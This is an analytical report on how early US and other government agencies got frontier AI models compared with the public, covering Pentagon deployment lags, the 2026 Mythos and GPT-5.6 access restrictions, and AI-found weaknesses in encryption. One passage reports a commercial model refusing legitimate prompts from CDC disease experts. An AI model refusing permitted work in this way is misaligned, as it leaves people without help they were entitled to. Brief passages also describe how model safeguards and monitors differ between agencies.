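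In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (August 2025), Anthropic did report one result. The agency had given it a list of warning signs that people without clearances could read, which Anthropic used to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught 94.8% of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Outsiders can learn from this how well the filter works, but not how much the model behind it knows, because the published score could be the same whether the model could design a bomb or knew nothing useful about one.

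Independent researchers can't easily fill this gap. They could ask a public model about nuclear bomb design, but they would need classified knowledge to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and publishing a correct one could be a crime. CAISI's mandate lists hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it will test for in unclassified evaluations, but not nuclear weapons.

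The agency doesn't publish even the unremarkable results of these tests, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from its silence. The government could still release a one-line conclusion, such as whether a model gives a trained physicist any real help building a bomb, without revealing how one works.

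## When governments actually got each model

For judging whether governments have stronger AI than the public, the dates when officials received each model are better evidence than test reports. According to the dates that have come out, the few officials who test new models tend to get them days or weeks before the public. Most other government employees get them after the public, often weeks later, and people on classified networks have sometimes waited more than a year.

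The table compares each model's public release date with the earliest known dates of access for government testers, ordinary officials doing unclassified work, and users of classified networks, which are separate from the internet. A dash means the date is missing or doesn't apply.

| Model | Public release | Government testing | Ordinary government use | Classified network | Government's lead or lag |
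| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | — | — | Installed 2 May 2024, still awaiting approval | More than 13 months behind |
| Claude Gov | None | — | — | Pentagon, March 2025 | No public version to compare |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | — | Pentagon, April 2026 | — | Eight weeks behind |
| Mythos Preview | None; guarded model of the same class on 9 June 2026 | April 2026 or earlier | CISA, about the second week of June 2026 | — | NSA and CAISI at least 40 days ahead; CISA about level |
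| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 or earlier | On offer to agencies 10 July; health department staff in late July | — | Testing at least 13 days ahead; use one day to three weeks behind |
| ChatGPT Mil (version not named) | — | — | Pentagon, 31 August 2026 | — | 53 days behind if it runs GPT-5.6, more if it runs an older model |

The lags in the table are fairly exact, but the leads are minimums, because vendors and agencies announce the day a service opens and hardly anyone announces the day a tester received an unreleased model. For instance, METR dated its early observations of Mythos 5.2, but no government agency seems to have published when its own access to that model began. The record therefore probably makes governments look further behind than they are.

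### The wait on classified networks

Microsoft began work in 2022 on a way for American spies to use OpenAI's technology without an internet connection. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the job took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. A model based on GPT-4 went live on the isolated network on 2 May 2024, more than 13 months after the public got GPT-4. In theory, about 10,000 people could use it. The model could read their files but not learn from them, so that secrets wouldn't leak from one user to another.

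Even then, intelligence officials had to test and approve the system before anyone could use it for real work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that a Microsoft executive declined to guess how long that would take, because the government controls the process. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, to the public eleven days after the installation. If ability had been doubling every four to eight months, the rates assumed earlier, the model on the secret network would have been at between a tenth and a third of the public level.

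Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be used for that work. OpenAI followed early in 2026, and by April Google had reportedly signed a deal for classified use of its Gemini models.

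Claude Gov is a different case because Anthropic built it only for American national security customers and never released it publicly. The Pentagon had been using the models since March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced them on 6 June 2025, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, so the Pentagon had been using a custom frontier model for two to three months before the public was told about it.

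That was a secret, but it probably misled few people about how capable AI was. According to Anthropic's announcement, the models refused less often when users gave them classified material and were better at understanding intelligence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data and working in certain languages. Anthropic gave no scores and did not claim the models were better overall than its public ones.

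The larger difference was in what people could use the models for. The public version's safeguards can block requests, but Claude Gov's monitor only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The Pentagon's contract terms also allowed work that ordinary customers aren't allowed to do, such as offensive hacking operations and some intelligence collection.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

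In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered its digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release". The department made this a primary criterion for buying models and warned against working with models that are "months or years old". A new board may waive any rule that gets in the way, unless the rule is set by statute.

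The target, like Trump's later memorandum on the capability gap, assumes that the public has the newer models. Even if the Pentagon met the target every time, its staff would get each model after ordinary customers.

The best place to check the target is GenAI.mil, a website where the Pentagon's three million staff can use commercial AI for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the site passed a million users in two months, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million by the end of August 2026.

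Google took eight weeks to bring Gemini 3.1 Pro to GenAI.mil, missing the 30-day target by nearly four weeks. The head of its government business still presented this as fast, telling Nextgov/FCW that users were "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers" (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). Some Pentagon users had already used a preview version for several weeks, so a few may have had the model within 30 days.

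ChatGPT took much longer. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would bring a custom version to the platform. In June one of its officials expected to open the service in early July. ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). xAI's Grok opened the same day, although the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around December.

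The Department of War didn't name the model version when it launched ChatGPT Mil, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how far its access lagged behind the public release. If the service runs GPT-5.6, the lag was 53 days.

The target is harder to meet for a first installation, since OpenAI and the Pentagon had to build a secure environment as well as install a model. Updates should go faster now that the environment exists. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was late even though it was an update to a service that had been running for months.

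### Why the models arrive late

Civilian agencies waited one day for GPT-5.6, mainly because OpenAI had already completed the slow security approval. The government's FedRAMP program checks the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations, under a newer procedure that relies more on automated checks. The authorisation covers the service rather than a particular model, so OpenAI can add a new model without starting over.

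OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It offered the model to federal customers the next day, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). DiMolfetta's August date for the federal release seems to be when the news came out. Using that date would make the lag about a month.

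Agency staff can't always use a model as soon as it is offered to their agency. The Department of Health and Human Services, one of the larger customers, made GPT-5.6 available to its staff only in late July. Price can also slow agencies down. In September OpenAI agreed to waive its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halve its usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

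The Pentagon's route is slower because it keeps sensitive data away from the commercial versions of these models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that GenAI.mil's models have to meet Impact Level 5, the department's highest standard for cloud systems that hold unclassified data. A former defence official told Nextgov/FCW that the preparation was "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions and assemble the data the model will use. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

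Google says it gets approval faster than its competitors because it separates government customers with software rather than giving them their own data centres. That won't help much on a network with no outside connection, where someone has to install each new model on machines the vendor can't reach.

Classified work also requires the government to vet the company. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. A new AI company with the world's best model could therefore sell it to the public for more than a year before the company could support the most secret projects.

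Contract disputes can keep a model out of government systems altogether. Anthropic was due to join GenAI.mil, but in autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its classified networks. A federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

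Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He claimed that users of Maven, a military intelligence system built by the software company Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but his remark suggests that some classified users had fairly recent models by September, and that the long wait for GPT-4 is a poor guide to the lag on classified networks today.

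### Old tools as well as old models

Comparing release dates understates how far behind many officials are, because a model is much more useful when it can work with other software. One official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other programs, use it to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), or use it inside an email inbox.

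That is a twelvefold difference. An eight-week lag at a four-month doubling time gives a ratio of only about 1.4, so the age of the models can't explain most of the difference. The estimate comes from one anonymous official, who may have picked a favourable task. Other staff do build agents, since Nextgov/FCW reported in April that GenAI.mil users had made more than 100,000 with a Google tool. Perhaps those agents can't reach the systems this official needed.

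Users on classified networks had similar limits. In Scientific American, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude on those networks as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She also said that even getting Microsoft Office installed at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

An outsider who uses a current model with all its tools may therefore have a better idea of what AI can do for office work than most people in the Pentagon. Officials may misjudge what frontier models can do if they go by the tool they have at work.

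### Ahead in one agency, behind in the next

In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA had to wait until June, although it defends civilian networks and would have benefited most from early access to a hacking model.

The Pentagon was removing Claude from its classified networks while the NSA, one of its own agencies, used Anthropic's strongest hacking model. DiMolfetta, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the NSA had special arrangements with Anthropic and was using versions of Mythos experimentally. Its staff tested the defences of US military networks and checked how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This went beyond pre-release evaluation. If the experiments worked, the NSA learned something about AI-assisted espionage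 that outsiders couldn't learn from a benchmark score.

The NSA's access was not guaranteed, though. During the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic, officials elsewhere in the government effectively cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5 for a time.

Agencies can protect themselves against this by running a copy on their own machines. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it can't see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic also said the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. But an installed copy stays the same until somebody approves and installs a new one, which delays upgrades. An agency that uses the company's own service can get a new model on the day of release, but it can also lose access overnight.

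US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, is trying to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that it was building systems that would let operators swap one model for another, including an open Chinese model.

Safeguards also differ between agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's disease experts, while defence agencies had a version with far fewer limits. Anthropic then worked with the public health agency to fix the problem.

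### "All the models"

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking a good deal with the leading developers. DiMolfetta called the remarks one of the clearest public signs that the NSA was dealing directly with them. But Kosiba did not name the companies, and he did not say which models the agency already used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

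"Access" could mean several things, as DiMolfetta pointed out. The NSA might send questions to a model on a company's servers, run its own copy, or borrow a model for security tests. The company could withdraw the model unless the agency ran its own copy. "All the models" is just as vague. If Kosiba meant everything on the market, the NSA would have the same models as a well-funded customer. If he meant models still in development, it would be ahead of everyone else outside the companies.

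It is unclear from Kosiba's remarks which he meant, but other records show that the government had at least one model before the public that summer. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, to about 20 partners approved by Washington (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The government's withheld messages clearing trusted partners begin on 25 June. Officials evidently knew about the model by then, though the dates don't show whether the NSA had tested it.

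### Britain and China

British testers have also had access to some models before release, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which UK AISI and its American counterpart tested together in 2024. But Britain's access depends on the companies' goodwill, as its reported exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 showed.

There seem to be no comparable public dates for when British officials began using each model in their own work. GCHQ would be the most interesting case, but it is not covered by the Freedom of Information Act. The British record can therefore show that testers sometimes got models before the public, but not whether analysts got them later than the public did.

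Chinese agencies have less need for special access because many of the best Chinese models are free to download. Once Moonshot released Kimi K3 for download, for example, an agency could have run it on a closed network without signing a contract or asking the company's permission. Whether any did is unknown. American agencies could do the same, which is presumably why Novotny wants systems that can run a Chinese model.

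China's regulators may also see some models early. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many kinds of chatbot before offering them to the Chinese public. The assessment mostly covers political content, so a regulator could examine a model for weeks without learning how well it can hack. The authorities don't appear to publish when they receive each model.

### Who is ahead, and at what

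American testers of hacking ability have the clearest lead, at least 13 days for GPT-5.6 and at least 40 days for Mythos Preview. If abilities double every four months, those leads amount to factors of about 1.1 and 1.3, so an outsider who ignored them would not be far wrong about most abilities. The error could be larger if hacking skill jumped suddenly, or if testers had the models well before the first public reports.

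A few intelligence and military offices also have a lasting advantage because their versions do work that the public versions refuse to do. Release dates don't capture this advantage, and these offices may still be using older models than the public has.

Civilian agencies can nearly keep up with the public in the AI they use for general office work, while most of the Pentagon is behind. Trump's June memorandum reflected a growing White House view that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate". If that is right, an agency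 can have AI with far greater general ability than the public's only when a company chooses to provide it.

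## Cases from 2026: Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the encryption warning

Reporters covered three episodes in 2026 in enough detail for outsiders to trace how news of an AI ability passed from a company to officials and then to everyone else. The episodes concern Anthropic's hacking model Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the weaknesses in internet encryption that led to a public warning in December.

Five dates matter in each case: when the developer learned of the ability, when the US government did, when selected partners did, when the public did, and when outsiders could first test it. Until the public hears of an ability, outsiders can't take it into account, even if officials have known about it for months. Once it is public, people who can't test it still have to rely on someone else's claims about how strong it is.

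| | Mythos | GPT-5.6 | Weaknesses in encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer knew | April 2026 or earlier | Before 12 June | Summer or autumn; exact dates withheld |
| US government knew | April or earlier | Before 12 June, according to an unnamed source | Progress from the summer, according to Axios |
| Selected partners | April, about 40 organisations | 26 June, about 20 | By 2 December, in private briefings |
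| Public learned that it existed | April | 25 June | 2 December |
| Outsiders could test it | 9 to 12 June, then again by mid-July (Fable 5, the version with safeguards) | 9 July | Not by 6 December |

Several of these are the latest possible dates, because companies seldom publish when they first noticed what a model could do.

### Mythos: announced in April, on sale in June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and declined to sell it to the public, arguing it was too good at attacking computer systems. About 40 organisations got access through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The NSA was using it too, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relied on two unnamed sources who spoke to Axios.

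So the public heard about Mythos at roughly the time the partners got it. For about two months, outsiders lacked a way to check Anthropic's description. Some were understandably sceptical, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also praising it. UK AISI published results for Mythos by name, so sceptics had at least one account from an organisation that wasn't selling the model.

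Washington reacted quickly. In early May 2026, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Fifteen months earlier, on his first day in office, Trump had revoked a Biden order that asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with possible military uses. Some officials now wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Critics and members of Congress could debate these plans as they took shape because Anthropic had announced the ability that prompted them.

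The same article described OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, as equal to Mythos. In CAISI's results, published in July, Mythos Preview scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks. Readers who believed the May article would have thought that publicly available models had caught up, but on that skill they probably hadn't. Critics of secrecy worry about this kind of misjudgment, although these readers did know that the restricted model existed.

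### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted customers and Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive, and Anthropic took both models offline for all customers, including Americans. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites only national security concerns as the reason.

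An export rule can cut off American users too. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to block everyone. Two weeks after the directive, some of Anthropic's own employees still couldn't use the models, perhaps because they were foreign citizens.

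According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and the company restored Mythos 5 on a limited basis around the end of June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Both models were back by mid-July, after weeks of negotiation. The public therefore went without Fable 5 for between two and five weeks. For part of that time, selected customers had Mythos 5, the less guarded model, while independent researchers had neither.

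People still knew that the models existed and roughly what they could do, but the suspension stopped any test that took longer than three days to set up and run, which includes most careful tests.

It may also have distorted comparisons with China. Axios reported around the end of June that two security evaluations had found Chinese AI systems level with the best American models at cybersecurity. About three weeks later, CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks. The two earlier evaluations may have measured different skills. But if the evaluators could compare the Chinese systems only with American models they had access to, they would have underestimated how capable the best American models were.

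Out of caution, Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for about two months in the spring. The government's order then made Fable 5 unavailable to outsiders for a shorter time, at most five weeks.

### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. If that's right, part of the government knew about the model at least 27 days before its public release on 9 July. Dated public records support a lead of only 13 days. Officials could have known about the model without testing it, but the White House had previewed its abilities by 25 June.

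The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported the plan the next day, citing a memo from Altman to employees. According to Axios, the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

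OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June. Its executives said that, as part of the approval process, the company sends the government a list of customers and gets feedback on it. They said they couldn't share how officials decide, and that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's order did not exist yet. *WIRED* reported this in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI said it went along because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release.

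GPT-5.6 went on general sale 13 days after the first partners got it. OpenAI had wanted a wider release from the start, so the government caused most of this short delay. During the delay, people knew the model's name and had OpenAI's statement that it was the company's best yet at hacking, biology and working as an agent. An outsider who followed the news therefore had little reason to misjudge how capable the best models were.

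The precedent set by the delay may matter more than the delay itself. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. One of CNBC's sources said officials would use it to decide which companies get new models, although the White House calls participation voluntary. The Next Web points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 at about the same time, and that K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Where K3 is as capable as an American model, officials who delay the American model don't hide much, because outsiders can see a similar ability in a model they can download.

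Companies also hide models without any official asking them to. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model caused an incident that began in May and became public only in July.

### What the companies found in encryption

The December case is different because officials and companies knew about a discovery for weeks or months before the public knew to ask about it.

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. In RSA, a widely used method, a computer multiplies two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the two primes from the result. A method that reduces the work of going backwards counts as a weakness, even if the reduction is too small to matter. Suppose an attack used to take 2^128 steps and a new method takes 2^110. That is about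 260,000 times less work, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40 million years.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption that uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government "promptly" and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

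So the ability in question is research-level mathematics applied to code-breaking, in models that only the companies and perhaps the government could use. The statement leaves out which encryption methods are weaker and by how much, so an outsider can't tell whether the discoveries resemble the 40-million-year example or are much closer to practical use.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their systems to post-quantum encryption over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Replacing a company's encryption in a hurry is expensive, so the new deadline is probably better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than reassuring statements are. It doesn't show that they expect an attack soon, since data that somebody records today could still be sensitive if it is decrypted in ten years.

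### Who asked whom to stop

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, gives the fullest account of the private dealings. It reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed.

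Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 7 December 2026). Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. The New York Times' sources said the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

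The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules, according to Reuters' sources. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit what customers can do in this field, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

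Much of this rests on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | On the record: three US agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The companies consulted officials on what to disclose and when | On the record: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Companies told the NSA and CAISI of their progress from the summer on | VandeHei, without naming a source |
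| The NSA or the administration asked companies to pause | Unnamed sources of Reuters and The New York Times; VandeHei, without naming a source |
| Google paused, and the NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources of Reuters |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, without naming a source |

The request to pause seems fairly well established, because several news organisations reported it and nobody involved has publicly denied it. Altman nearly confirmed the general arrangement on a podcast on 6 December, when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei's claim that the talks began in the summer is less certain. If he is right, officials knew of the companies' progress between ten weeks and just over five months before the public did,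 depending on when in the summer the talks began. The particular weaknesses may have come to light later.

Officials weren't necessarily holding back companies that wanted to speak. Anthropic and OpenAI say they urged the government to move "responsibly and quickly", but the NSA's public warning came sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. All three companies welcomed it. They would probably have kept the methods to themselves in any case, because security researchers normally give the people responsible time to fix a serious flaw before describing it in public.

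### The week of the warning

In late November rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA and that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem about whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. On 30 November Anthropic announced a more modest result, a new theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards, which unreleased Claude models had found and on which the company had published papers. Independent cryptographers soon judged that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Encryption in everyday use looked unaffected, and the rumours looked overblown.

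Two days later the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in replacing old encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and that it was unclear whether the disclosures went beyond what Anthropic had already published. In a statement of 5 December, the companies confirmed that they did, saying that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's papers.

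So a careful reader relying on the best independent experts on 1 December would have concluded that AI had found nothing wrong with the encryption in use, while two AI companies and the US government knew that it had. This is the clearest example from 2026 of secrecy leaving well-informed outsiders with a false belief. However, that belief concerned only one discovery, and anyone could still see from published results how good AI was at mathematics in general.

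Someone who saw only one of the government's two announcements on 2 December would have come away either calm or alarmed, depending on which one it was. One, which the NSA issued together with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) presents both. The two are consistent, because military secrets have to stay secret for decades and an enemy may already be storing the encrypted traffic.

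The warning alarmed many people. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claimed far more than the agency had written, although the article noted that no company had announced such a breakthrough. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Its title comes from a US official who also assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

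After Anthropic published its attack on the post-quantum standards, outside cryptographers could work out how much computing power it needed, and the alarm subsided. They couldn't do the same for the NSA's announcement, which named neither the discoveries nor the algorithms affected. The comparison is imperfect because companies publish harmless results more readily than dangerous ones, and a serious weakness would have frightened people however well somebody explained it. Because harmless results are more likely to be published, outsiders also had some reason to suspect that the withheld discoveries were worse.

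Outsiders also had fewer independent sources than it appeared. Eight technology companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the NSA's call after private briefings. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The remark shows that someone with technical staff took the matter seriously. But the eight companies' statement closely followed the NSA's wording, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with officials what to disclose. If the ten organisations settled on their message together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

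### What Congress and the public could have used earlier

There seems to be no public record of what the administration told Congress before 2 December. The intelligence committees may have had a classified briefing. Other members probably learned of the discoveries from the news, which is how Budd and Khanna learned of CAISI's silence.

A House subcommittee on cybersecurity has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* page lists witnesses from the security companies Dragos and Armadin, a trade coalition and the AI Now Institute. None of them is from the NSA or from a company that found a weakness, so members may hear well-informed opinions from witnesses who have not seen the discovery they are discussing.

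Earlier notice could have been useful even without the technical details. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If they recorded patient records that a hospital sent in October using an old form of encryption, better encryption in 2027 won't protect that copy. In December, officials told organisations to upgrade without revealing how any attack works, and they could presumably have issued a similar warning in the autumn. But they needed time to check the findings and write guidance, and a vague warning sends foreign code-breakers looking for the same weaknesses, though the December warning did that too.

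The pause may leave everyone knowing less, including officials. Companies test a model's code-breaking skill before they sell it. If they stop, neither they nor the public will know how strong that skill is, and the NSA will know only if it runs the tests itself. One of Geo News' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese AI only about 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The case for the pause is stronger if the main danger is theft, because rivals can't steal results that nobody has produced.

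Outside testers will find it harder to measure this ability because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A researcher who asks a public model to look for weaknesses in that cryptography will increasingly measure how well it refuses rather than how capable it is. If the NSA also gets its first look, officials will routinely learn of each new discovery before other outsiders, who may never be able to test the ability at all. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could even have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

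### "Several models"

VandeHei's most far-reaching claim, which has little to do with encryption, is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

The claim could mean much less than it seems to. The administration had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pulled in June and had GPT-5.6 held back, and newspapers reported all of this within days. "Several" could refer to just these three models. But VandeHei describes the heavier regulation as something the administration keeps secret, which suggests there are other models the public has never heard of. If there are, the government has lengthened the wait for them, and outsiders can't account for that delay. VandeHei's article doesn't give the names and dates that would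 settle the matter.

The meaning of "rejected" would also matter. Officials might have told a company to strengthen a model's safeguards and resubmit it, which would have delayed the public release by some weeks. Or the company may have shelved the model, and the government could have seen an ability that the public still hasn't encountered.

### Secrets that never came out

Any collection of cases like these leaves out secrets that are still being kept. Suppose companies and agencies began keeping ten discoveries secret in January, six came out within three months, and the other four will stay hidden for five years. In December an observer would know of only the six short-lived secrets and might conclude that they always come out within three months, when the true average is over two years. The three cases from 2026 took from days to a few months to come out. They are evidence of how long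 secrets last when they do come out, but not much evidence about the rest.

Each of these stories became public for a reason that wouldn't apply in every case. Anthropic announced Mythos itself and needed to enlist software makers. A memo to OpenAI's staff reached a reporter. The encryption findings came out because the government needed thousands of organisations to change their software, which it couldn't arrange in secret, and because AI companies with many employees and a public reputation also knew about the findings. If a small team at the NSA had used a model to find a weakness in another country's encryption, none of these reasons would have applied, and the public record of 2026 would look the same.

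## Tests that compare restricted models with public ones

When outsiders know about a restricted model, test scores give some idea of how much better it is than the models anyone can buy. Most published comparisons measure hacking ability, and the most thorough ones cover Anthropic's Mythos models.

### Seven months ahead of trend

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The group fitted a straight line to model scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which partners received on 7 April, scored about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

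The restricted model was seven months ahead of the trend, but GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was itself about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The restricted model therefore led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months of ordinary progress, though the wide intervals make that figure uncertain.

Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at it. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already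 scanned.

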